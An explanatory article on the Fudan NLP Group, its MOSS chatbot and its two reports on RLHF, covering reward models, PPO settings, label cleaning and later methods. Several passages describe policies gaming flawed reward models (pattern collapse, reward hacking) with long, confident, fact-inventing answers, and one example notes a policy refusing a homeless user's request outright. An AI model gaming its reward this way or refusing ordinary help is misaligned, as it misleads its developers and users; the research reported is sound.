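# Qi Zhang, the Fudan NLP Group and open-source RLHF research in China

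## The Fudan NLP Group, the MOSS chatbot and how RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model to produce answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. In 2023 and 2024 the natural language processing (NLP) group at Fudan University in Shanghai published two reports on the method, together with training code, reward models and data. The first, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* by Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), cites the lack of open-source implementations as a reason for the release. RLHF training often fails and each failed run uses a lot of computing, so many researchers did not dare to begin.

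The same group had already built MOSS, a chatbot that went online in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT. MOSS made the group known to the public, but the group's reputation in RLHF comes from the two reports, which have largely different authors and use different models.

### The people

Fudan University lists seven teachers in the group. Xuanjing Huang, Xipeng Qiu and Qi Zhang are full professors, and Tao Gui is a pre-tenured associate professor. Huang, who earned a doctorate at Fudan in 1998 and has published more than 200 papers, heads the laboratory. Qiu led the MOSS project. The first RLHF report lists four corresponding authors, whom readers can contact about it. They are Zhang, Gui and the report's first two authors, Rui Zheng and Shihan Dou.

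Qi Zhang works on natural language processing and information retrieval, the field behind search engines. According to a biography on the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) wiki, he received his first degree from Shandong University in 2003 and his doctorate from Fudan in 2009, and has been at Fudan's School of Computer Science since April 2009.

Qi Zhang is a common name, which makes his papers hard to identify. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Qi Zhang 0001*, alongside 65 other researchers called Qi Zhang, two of them also at Fudan, in mathematics and in chemistry. Two 2024 papers under his entry, one on news recommendation and one on audit logs, probably belong to somebody else, since neither has Gui, Huang or Qiu among its authors. The *Qi Zhang* author page in the ACL Anthology, the association's paper archive, has a warning about six namesakes. Co-authors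 are the best check, because he writes most of his recent work with Gui and Huang.

His part in MOSS is less clear. When the chatbot appeared, TechNode quoted "Zhang Qi" as a core member of the Fudan team. But *MOSS*, the paper that a journal accepted in March 2024, lists neither Qi Zhang nor Tao Gui among its 24 authors; its second author is Xiaotian Zhang. Qi Zhang may have helped at the start, or the reporter may have meant the laboratory as a whole. The published record credits MOSS to Qiu's team.

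### How RLHF works

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model contains a good deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions, and may continue a question with more questions. RLHF turns such a model into an assistant in three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers collect example conversations and train the model to imitate the answers. This teaches it the format of a dialogue and roughly what a helpful reply looks like. But SFT needs good answers to imitate, and for many prompts people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

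In the second stage, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. The developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward model is needed because the third stage requires a score for every answer the language model tries out, and no team of annotators could keep up.

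To build a reward model, Zheng and colleagues take a pre-trained language model, remove the last layer, which would normally choose the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs one score at the end of the text. They then train it to make the following quantity, the pairwise loss, as small as possible:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer (w for "wins") and y_l the rejected one (l for "loses"). r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer y_w.

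Suppose the two scores are equal. Then σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69, the value for a coin toss. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has the wrong way round and hardly at all on those it already separates well. Note also that only the difference counts. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. (Readers who go to the 2023 report will find the minus sign missing from its first formula. The full training loss, one equation later, has it.)

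The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model in training, now called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores it. From this score the developers subtract a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model:

total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL(policy, SFT model)

The number η sets how large the deduction is. According to Zheng and colleagues, the deduction is meant to keep the policy trying varied answers instead of settling early on one kind, and to keep those answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores mean little for text far outside that range.

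An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy. A single score for a whole answer does not show how much each of its several hundred tokens contributed, so another model, the critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO makes a token more likely in future if the outcome is better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is worse. To limit the size of each step, PPO gives no further benefit for moving a token's probability in the same direction once it has changed by more than a set fraction of its old value, often 20%. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

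This design creates two problems. First, it takes a lot of computing power, because the developers must run four large models together: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a copy of the SFT model for the KL penalty. Second, no person judges the answers inside the training loop. If the reward model consistently overrates some kind of answer, the policy will learn to give it, and the score will keep rising while the answers get worse. Qiu's team faced the first problem and chose a way around it.

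### MOSS: launch, collapse and release

The team opened MOSS to the public on 20 February 2023. The chatbot was named after a quantum computer in the Chinese science fiction film *The Wandering Earth 2*. State media called it the first Chinese rival to ChatGPT, posts about it drew tens of millions of hits on the social network Weibo, and the servers failed within hours. The developers apologised the next day, Arab News reported in *China Fudan University team apologises after ChatGPT-style platform crashes hours after launch* (2023). They described MOSS as "still a very immature model" and said that an academic laboratory could not match ChatGPT. They then limited access to invited users.

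MOSS had 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against the 175 billion that press reports gave for ChatGPT, and it made more factual mistakes. It also worked better in English than in Chinese. In Lin's *Q&A with MOSS artificial intelligence research team* (2023), a China Daily interview, the team explained that good public datasets in Chinese were scarce and that it had wanted to test the technical approach first. Tianxiang Sun, a leading developer, acknowledged in Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot has potential for enterprise application* (2023) that the quality of the answers varied, especially in Chinese. Qiu presented the small size as an advantage because a company could fine-tune MOSS on its own data and use it in its business.

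In April Qiu made a broader argument for open release, reported in Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023). Qiu argued that OpenAI had rich investors and plenty of data, while Chinese developers, including Baidu, had less of both and were duplicating low-value work because they kept their data separate. An open model might be a "China path", giving firms a common base on which they could build for shopping, teaching or medicine. This argument is about avoiding wasted effort, and it does not depend on outsiders being able to inspect how a model acquires its preferences.

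On 21 April 2023, a day after the launch date given by Wenhui Daily (2023), the team released code, data and models for the third version of MOSS. According to the model card, OpenMOSS's *moss-moon-003-sft*, anyone could download the pre-trained base model, the SFT model from the first stage of alignment, a version that can call tools such as a search engine and a calculator, and compressed copies, the smallest of which could load on a single consumer graphics card. The team had also published a small portion of the main SFT dataset, which has about 1.1 million conversations. The parts closest to RLHF, namely the preference model, the preference data and the final chatbots trained with them, were still to be released, "in the near future" according to the card.

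### Preference training without reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues describe that missing part in their paper. A university could not pay annotators on OpenAI's scale, so they used other companies' models to generate most of the training data. They wrote 188 prompts by hand and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand these into more than a million prompts and conversations, on which they trained the first public MOSS. The public test then supplied about 100,000 prompts from real users. More than half were general knowledge questions, and 13.5% were about code. The team picked about 10,000 of the user prompts as new seeds, from which gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, wrote the 1.1 million conversations for the next round of SFT.

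The resulting model beat the first version on 71% of 1,200 user prompts held back from training and lost on 17%. Against gpt-3.5-turbo, its teacher model, it won on 27%, tied on 32% and lost on 41%.

To build preference data, the team took another 113,000 conversations and collected six different final answers to each, from four older and mostly weaker OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and MOSS itself. They used GPT-4 to label the better answer in each of the fifteen possible pairs. Sun and colleagues then trained a preference model on these labels, with the same pairwise loss as above. Its choices matched GPT-4's on 96.6% of the pairs in a validation set.

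That figure is less impressive than it looks because, according to the paper, the six models differ so much in strength that the better answer is usually obvious. The team had first tried comparing several answers from one model, but these were hard to tell apart even for gpt-3.5-turbo.

The developers then used the preference model to score 100,000 answers from the SFT data, sorted the answers into six groups from worst to best, and labelled the groups 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They put the label in front of each answer as a quality tag and ran ordinary fine-tuning again, where RLHF would have used reinforcement learning. MOSS thus learned what answers with each tag look like. In use, the software always inserts the tag for 100, and the model continues with the kind of answer that followed that tag in training. The developers call this preference-aware training.

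The trick is rather elegant and takes little computation, since it needs no critic and no second copy of the model. Its weak point is that the answers to be sorted all came from gpt-3.5-turbo. The preference model had learned to tell strong models from weak ones, but it now had to rank answers from a single model, a task the team had found hard, and the 96.6% figure is little evidence of how well it did that.

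The authors avoided PPO because it needs several additional models and is sensitive to its settings, but they ran it once on the same prompts for comparison. Both methods improved on the SFT model, and they performed about equally well when compared directly. Wins, ties and losses each made up between 31.1% and 35.8% of the comparisons, so neither method led by as much as five percentage points, which is about the margin of error with 1,200 prompts.

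This is doubtful evidence against PPO, because Sun and colleagues give one set of values for the PPO run and report no search for better ones. By their own account, PPO depends heavily on these values. A fair reading is that preference-aware training matched an untuned PPO with fewer resources. Zhang, Gui and their students took up the open question of whether a well-tuned PPO would have done better.

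MOSS was not trained with RLHF in the strict sense, because GPT-4 rather than people made the judgments and the final training was supervised.

### MOSS is not MOSS-RLHF

The MOSS-RLHF repository contains the code for the two *Secrets of RLHF* reports but, despite its name, not the RLHF training of MOSS. Zheng and colleagues built their English reward model on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. For Chinese they used OpenChineseLLaMA, which is LLaMA-7B with further pre-training on Chinese text, and the policy in their main PPO experiments also started from that model. MOSS is more than twice as large and is based on CodeGen, a model for writing program code.

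The feedback also differs. The human judgements for the RLHF report came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 39,000 Chinese pairs that hired annotators labelled. The projects share a laboratory, a name and five authors: Sun, Qiu, Huang, Hang Yan and Zhangyue Yin.

Later work under the MOSS name is further from RLHF. Qiu leads a team called OpenMOSS under the Shanghai Innovation Institution, in collaboration with Fudan and the company MOSI Intelligence. As of 2026, the team releases models for speech, sound and video. Its *MOSS-Audio* (2026) is a set of four open models that answer questions about speech, music and everyday noises.

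The 2023 report is about reinforcement learning, which MOSS did not use, and recommends a set of PPO settings called PPO-max.

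## The 2023 report on PPO and its released code

Much of the earlier advice on PPO came from games and simulated control tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested which parts of it hold for language models and combined the settings that worked into PPO-max.

### One PPO step

In the Fudan experiments, the policy and the frozen reference model used for the KL penalty start from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model. The critic normally starts as a copy of the reward model.

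Each step begins with a batch of 128 prompts. Once the policy has answered them and the reward model has scored the answers, the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token:

reward at token i = r(x, y_i) − η · KL(policy, SFT model) at token i

Suppose an answer scores 2 and the KL over all its tokens adds up to 10. Fudan's main test of the penalty set η to 0.05, which would deduct 0.5 and leave a reward of 1.5. Anthropic had used 0.001, which would deduct only 0.01.

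Next the software estimates each token's advantage, meaning how much better things went than the critic expected. It starts from this difference:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the critic's prediction before token t, r_t is the reward at that token, and γ is a discount on later rewards, which developers of language models usually set to 1 (no discount). If the critic predicts 1.0 before a token and 1.4 after it, and the KL penalty is negligible, δ is 0.4. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then adds the differences at later tokens, with shrinking weights:

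A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

λ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, only the critic's next prediction counts, so the critic's errors directly affect the policy. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the actual reward minus the critic's prediction, which is right on average but noisy. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.9. At that value, a difference fifty tokens later has a weight of about 0.005, which becomes a problem when answers are thousands of tokens long.

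The last part is the update. Let ρ be the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO adjusts the policy to make the average of the following quantity as large as possible:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token with an advantage of 2 has reached a ratio of 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5 × 2 = 3, the clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and PPO uses the smaller. Raising the ratio further would still give 2.4, so it wouldn't improve the objective. If the advantage is −2 instead, the products are −3 and −2.4. PPO uses −3, which lowering the token's probability would improve. Clipping therefore limits how far PPO raises the probability of a good token in one step, without preventing it from correcting the probability of a bad one.

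The critic learns at the same time. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that actually followed.

### Pattern collapse

In long runs of ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training loss settled, as expected in a healthy run, but human judges and GPT-4 found no matching improvement in the answers. The policy was repeating a few patterns that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. When this happens, the distribution of reward scores also develops a long tail of abnormally high values.

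Such habits may come from the reward models' mistakes. The team examined the test pairs on which the reward model and annotators disagreed most. In Chinese, the reward model had given higher scores to the longer answers, which often contained invented facts. For a question about the gymnast Zou Kai, for example, it gave a much higher score to a longer biography with the wrong birth date and birthplace. In English, it gave a higher score to an answer that described kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, as a porridge than to one that asked the user for more details. Training against such a reward model will tend to produce long, confident answers, and the collapsed policies did write longer ones.

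Since a run can go wrong without any warning sign in the reward or loss, the researchers recommend also tracking perplexity (how uncertain the model is about its next token), answer length and the KL divergence from the SFT model. In the collapsed runs, perplexity fell and answers grew longer, and all three measures moved sharply when reward diverged from human judgement. Recording them takes almost no extra work. But they only show that a run is going wrong, and the researchers say they found it hard to tell two similarly good models apart.

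The reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict PPO's results either. After 200 of 1,000 training steps, the accuracy was about as high as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version.

### The settings in PPO-max

Most of the tests used a random subset of the Chinese data. The SFT model was trained on a million instruction examples, and PPO used 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The team stopped many runs once it had seen enough to compare them, so the tests are better evidence of which settings keep training stable than of which give the best final model.

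**Reward normalisation and clipping.** The software subtracts the average of past rewards from each reward, divides by the standard deviation of those past rewards and cuts off anything beyond a limit. This steadied training for a while. With a tight limit of 0.3, however, the quantities used as warning signs of collapse kept rising, which suggests that training would still have collapsed later. Looser limits ended in higher rewards, but according to the report these do not mean better answers in human evaluation. PPO-max uses the technique with a loose limit, alongside other constraints. Dividing by the standard deviation alone, without subtracting the average or clipping, made no visible difference.

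Applying the same operation to advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune, and it conflicted with clipping the critic's loss. The report therefore recommends controlling instability at the reward level.

The **KL penalty** was the most important setting. Anthropic had reported no significant effect from its small penalty, but Zheng and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.05 allowed much longer training. A larger coefficient keeps the policy closer to the SFT model and lowers the reward it reaches. The answers improved even when the divergence stayed close to zero, which indicates that RLHF can improve a model's answers without changing its language much. Varying the clipping range ε had little effect and could not replace the penalty.

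An **entropy bonus** rewards the policy for keeping its choice of tokens varied. It can stabilise training, but it needed a cap, and changing that cap by only 10% made the report's training runs fail. With the right cap it was still no better than the KL penalty, so PPO-max leaves it out.

**Critic pre-training.** PPO-max initializes the critic as a copy of the reward model, then pre-trains it. The copy is an imperfect start because a reward model scores finished answers, while a critic has to score unfinished ones. Starting the critic from the SFT model instead gave similar results. The team found that training the critic alone until its predictions were accurate, before updating the policy, gave a steadier start.

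The team also applied PPO directly to a pre-trained model, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model's command of language deteriorated badly, and the team concluded that SFT is indispensable.

PPO-max also limits the size of each parameter update, clips the critic's loss and keeps only a small store of past answers, so the policy learns from recent ones. With these settings the team trained for 10,000 steps without a collapse.

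### Results

Human annotators compared the RLHF models with the SFT models they came from. On English prompts about harmlessness, they preferred the RLHF answer in 62% of cases and the SFT answer in 5%; the rest were ties. For example, when asked for a scam aimed at old people, the SFT model supplied a plan with a fake charity, while the RLHF model refused. The gap was smaller on helpfulness, at 44% to 30%. The RLHF model also came out ahead on both kinds of prompt in Chinese. GPT-4 was used as a second judge, and its ratings showed more ties on harmful prompts and a larger gain in helpfulness than the human ratings did.

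GPT-4 judged the models against ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) on harmlessness only. ChatGPT beat the SFT model on 45% of the English prompts and the RLHF model on 24%. In Chinese, the figures were 37% and 29%. The introduction claims "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT" for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but according to the results section they "still lag behind". The latter is the better summary, because fewer losses can simply mean more ties and the comparison did not cover helpfulness.

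PPO also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions from 52 subjects. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the PPO stage made the drop smaller. Zheng and colleagues list this mixing as part of PPO-max, but their C-Eval chart shows PPO-max and the mixed version as separate models, so it is unclear which version the judges saw.

The report states considerable limits. The researchers worked mainly with one model size and did not study how the results change with more parameters or data. They considered their preference data, 160,000 English and 39,000 Chinese pairs, neither good enough nor large enough to evaluate the reward models fully. They ran few standard benchmarks. They aimed more at stability than at final quality, and still had no measure that could predict quality during training.

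### What the team released

According to the project's page, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), the team released the Chinese reward model on 12 July 2023, the English reward and SFT models on 13 July, and the English policy model after RLHF on 14 July. It also released the PPO training code. Citing "protocol restrictions", presumably Meta's terms for LLaMA, the team posted only the differences between its model weights and those of LLaMA-7B, so users had to obtain the original model and add the differences to it.

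Ecosyste.ms' copy of the page, *MOSS-RLHF*, lists three licences. The code is under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The models are under the GNU AGPL 3.0, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer users its source code. The data is under CC BY-NC 4.0, which prohibits commercial use, but the only datasets on the release list are versions of HH-RLHF from January 2024.

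The list includes neither the Chinese preference pairs nor a Chinese policy model. The team says on the page that it could not release the Chinese SFT model "because of some limitations". An outside group could repeat the English training with HH-RLHF and the released models, but it could not rerun the comparisons that led to PPO-max's recommended settings, because most of them used the Chinese model and data.

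### How the advice has aged

Eighteen months later, many developers dropped the critic altogether. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a reasoning model that it had trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and the group's average takes the place of the critic's prediction:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

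If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO cannot credit good steps more than bad ones in the same answer. But developers have one fewer large model to train.

DeepSeek also changed the source of the reward. For mathematics and code, it checked answers with rules and test cases instead of learned reward models, because the policy tends to exploit those models' errors in long training runs. Its first version, R1-Zero, skipped SFT, which Zheng and colleagues had called indispensable. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek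 restored supervised training for the final R1. The Fudan advice on SFT was too general, though it still makes sense for a small conversational model.

The KL penalty has also become less common. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes applying plain PPO directly to a base model, with λ = 1, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. The resulting model outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DeepSeek's R1-Zero method, using a tenth of the training steps. The penalty was probably unnecessary because it mainly protects against a reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar text, and a program that checks the final answer makes far fewer mistakes. (The Fudan group reported in 2024 that cleaner preference data can steady PPO without the penalty.) A program can't check chat responses this way, so DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general prompts. It used them only in the last 400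 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use led to reward hacking, which closely resembles what the Fudan team had called pattern collapse.

Later tests give more support to Zheng and colleagues' advice to pre-train the critic. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied PPO at ByteDance on problems that need long written reasoning. A critic copied from the reward model gave low scores to unfinished text, which made early tokens look better than they were and drove the policy towards short answers. The team pre-trained the critic and set λ to 1 for its training, so that the final reward reached the early tokens undiminished. Together, these changes raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. Zheng and colleagues' finding that the critic's starting point hardly matters therefore does not carry over to long answers.

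In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) tested the settings one at a time on 1,460 mathematics problems that their model could already solve. A sound method should score nearly full marks on these, but ordinary PPO collapsed, partly because of its clipping rule. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping sets in, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Training became stable when they limited the absolute change in probability instead. They also advise against normalising advantages, because the advantages are tiny once the policy is nearly perfect, and dividing by their small spread turns noise into large updates. Critic pre-training brought no benefit on this small dataset, although they used a short warm-up in their larger experiments.

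Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it is more relevant to the critic than to reward clipping or the KL penalty in chat training. PPO remains established in chat training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still count it among the most widely adopted methods.

Critics are coming back into use in reasoning and agent training, where a model works through a task over many steps. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write that open-source developers had largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs and found no general winner. PPO usually did better when each update used few answers, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. For agents that work in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated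 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, the two methods performed equally well and GRPO took less compute.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a critic with a single answer per prompt and beat GRPO on coding and mathematics with tools. Z.AI trained its open model GLM-5.2 this way. The researchers found it essential to pre-train the critic on a large amount of data, which goes much further than the Fudan recommendation. That critic is not public, but *Li2SAO* (2026) describes a reproduction without it, which did better than GRPO on agent tasks but lagged well behind early in training.

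## The 2024 report on reward models and the work that followed

PPO-max limits the damage a flawed reward model can do, but it does not fix the flaws. In January 2024, six months after the first report, the group published a second report, this one on reward models, with co-authors from the camera maker Hikvision.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses two problems. First, many preference labels are wrong or arbitrary. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on about 73%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Second, a reward model is trained on answers from the SFT model, but during PPO it scores answers from a policy that keeps changing. After a while it gives the policy's answers to a prompt nearly the same score, so the policy has little to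 learn from.

### Preference strength

Checking some 170,000 HH-RLHF pairs by hand would have been expensive, so the team used reward models to find the doubtful ones. They trained ten models on the same pairs, each in a different random order. For every pair, they computed each model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). The average of these ten gaps is the preference strength, and their standard deviation measures how much the gap varies between models.

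A positive average means that the models' scores agree with the annotator's label. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had been trained on those same labels.

Three dialogues from the report show the range of gaps. In the first, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap is −5.86, and σ(−5.86) is about 0.003, so the reward models in effect give the annotator's choice a 0.3% chance of being the better answer. In the second, a user wanted help with a running routine, and both answers were just questions about what kind the user had in mind. The gap is 0.0027 and the probability 50.07%. In the third, a user asked for a singer's home address, and the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that gave an address. The gap is 9.16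 and the probability 99.99%.

As a check, the team had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, sorted the pairs by preference strength and compared GPT-4's labels with the annotators' in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of the strongest 500 pairs, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero and only 16.4% of the weakest 500.

They also split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. All the useful information seemed to be in the remaining 60%. The strongest tenth did not produce the best model. That model's training loss fell quickly towards zero while its validation loss rose, which suggests that it had learned superficial patterns.

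The selection method partly determines the result for the weakest pairs. The team chose them because their labels contradict what ten models had learned from the whole dataset, so a model trained only on them will contradict the rest of the data. The annotators may still have been right, because HH-RLHF mixes pairs about helpfulness with pairs about harmlessness, and a label that looks like a mistake by one standard may be sensible by the other. GPT-4's labels are better evidence of whether the annotators were wrong, since GPT-4 had no part in the sorting.

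### Repairing the labels

A wrong label does far more harm than its share of the data suggests. The pairwise loss weights each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(gap). This weight is 0.997 for the mislabelled dialogue about studying and about 0.0001 for the clear, correctly labelled one about the singer's address, so the mislabelled pair is weighted thousands of times as heavily.

The simplest remedy is to flip the labels of the weakest pairs. Reward models retrained on the two weakest tenths with flipped labels did much better on the validation set, so these pairs contain usable information.

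Label smoothing is more cautious. It treats each label as probably rather than certainly right, with this loss:

−[(1 − α) log p + α log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, and α is the assumed chance of error. If α is 0.1, the loss is lowest when p is 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. Beyond that point the loss rises again, so greater certainty does not reduce it. Smoothing also helped with the strongest pairs, because the loss could no longer fall to zero on superficial patterns alone.

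The third remedy, an adaptive margin, asks for a wide gap on clear pairs and a narrow one on close pairs. The formula in the report subtracts the margin outside the sigmoid and the logarithm. There it is a constant, which changes the value of the loss but not its gradient, and so cannot affect training. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the margin did change the results. The working form has the margin inside the sigmoid, as in the documentation of Swift, another training framework:

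−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

In the Fudan method, the margin m is the preference strength. If the gap is 3 and m is 2, the loss is about 0.31 instead of 0.05, so training still pushes the model to separate the answers further. For a suspect pair, m is negative. In the dialogue about studying, where the gap is −5.86, a margin of −5.86 would cut the force on the reward model from 0.997 to 0.5, so the wrong label would still push the model in the wrong direction, but about half as hard.

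That may explain why the margin was not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues compared it with flipping, flipping plus margin, and smoothing plus margin on three validation sets, which used the original labels, GPT-4's labels, and only the pairs on which the two agreed. The ordinary reward model and the one with only a margin did best on the original labels, peaking at about 4,500 steps, but their accuracy fluctuated on the other two sets. They had learned the annotators' mistakes, which raised their accuracy on a validation set with the same kind of mistakes. The three methods that corrected or softened labels were steadier and better overall.

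Research on adaptive margins continues. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2026) describes a version for subjective judgements that improved ordinary reward models by 2.95% on general tasks and 4.85% on role-playing.

The team released its reward model training code and the annotated data on 15 January 2024, three days after the report, according to the release list in the MOSS-RLHF repository. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* describes 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs. Each pair has the individual reward model scores, their mean and their standard deviation, and the validation pairs also have GPT-4's labels. Other researchers can use these scores to choose their own cut-off, or test another rule for finding bad labels, without first training ten models. The card lists the Apache 2.0 licence, but the repository's general terms for data prohibit commercial use, so a company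 would need to find out which terms apply before using the annotations.

### PPO without the KL penalty

The first report called constraints on the policy the key to stable PPO, and the KL penalty the most important of them. The group next refined this penalty. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023), Zheng, Shen and colleagues, several of whom were at ByteDance, developed a form of PPO that stops the policy from collecting easy rewards and neglecting difficult prompts.

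They added a classifier to the critic and trained it to sort the policy's answers into two groups with as large a difference in reward as possible. They then trained the policy to raise its average reward while keeping this difference small. They also multiplied the KL penalty by the classifier's probability that an answer belonged to the higher-scoring group, which left the policy freer to explore where it was performing badly.

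On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred this method on 40.4% of prompts and PPO with a fixed KL penalty on 25.9%. When the team removed the group objective and kept only the variable penalty, the lead shrank to 31.1% against 30.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from treating the two groups more equally. PPO without a KL penalty was unstable on HH-RLHF and tended to produce meaningless text.

Three months later, Wang and colleagues ran PPO without the penalty to see how much the reward model mattered, again using the same dataset and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With the ordinary reward model, or the one with only a margin, the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model rose sharply late in training and fluctuated strongly. With the three reward models that had corrected or softened labels, it rose steadily, and perplexity stayed fairly stable.

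So the KL penalty had been compensating, at least in part, for bad labels, whereas the first report had treated instability mainly as a problem of PPO's settings. This does not justify dropping the penalty. The runs lasted 2,000 iterations, compared with 10,000 steps in the long PPO-max run, and if divergence keeps rising, the policy will eventually produce text far from what its reward model was trained on. The team kept a penalty of 0.05 in its experiments with repeated training.

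The cleaned reward models also improved answers, by a large amount on harmful prompts and a smaller amount on ordinary requests for help. In one example, a homeless user wanted to live in a Walmart. The SFT model gave tips on blending in with customers, and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model refused to answer. The policy trained with smoothed labels and a margin advised against it and suggested local organisations that help with shelter.

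### MetaRM and repeated training

Even a perfectly labelled dataset covers only the kinds of answer it contains, so better labels do not solve the second problem. The report describes two attempts to make the reward model better at telling answers apart.

One method is contrastive learning. The report's best version uses SimCSE, which runs each text through the reward model twice, randomly switching off a few of the model's internal units each time. Training makes the two resulting representations more similar to each other and less similar to those of other texts. This made rewards steadier during PPO but improved the final answers only slightly.

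The other is MetaRM, which adapts the reward model to the policy's new answers without new human labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues document the problem it addresses in a separate paper, *MetaRM* (2024). They drew two answers from the policy to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the gap between the two answers' reward scores varied less across prompts as PPO went on.

Each MetaRM training step has four parts. The software first takes several of the current policy's answers to the same prompt and measures how far apart their scores are by averaging σ(|score difference|) over all pairs of answers. It then makes a temporary copy of the reward model and adjusts the copy's parameters to spread these scores out. Next, it computes the copy's ordinary pairwise loss on the original human-labelled pairs. Finally, it uses the resulting gradient to update the original reward model. According to the paper's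 derivation, this gives more weight to human-labelled pairs when training on them also helps to separate the scores of the policy's new answers.

The team then ran PPO with the updated reward model, sampled new answers from the resulting policy and repeated the process. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the SFT model's, with the human judges' figure in brackets.

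| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 (48) | 39 (44) | 51 (54) |
| 2 | 65 (63) | 62 (65) | 55 (57) |
| 3 | 69 (72) | 73 (69) | 67 (63) |
| 4 | 64 (68) | 67 (65) | 78 (77) |
| 5 | – | – | 72 (69) |

The dialogue tests used 100 prompts each, so a drop from 69 to 64 could easily be chance. But both GPT-4 and human judges rated the last round worse on all three tasks. The reward was still rising in the fourth round of dialogue training, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it may no longer have been reliable. One weakness of the method is that spreading the scores out does not ensure that the better answer gets the higher score. That depends entirely on the old labels, which become less relevant as the policy moves away from the answers that people judged.

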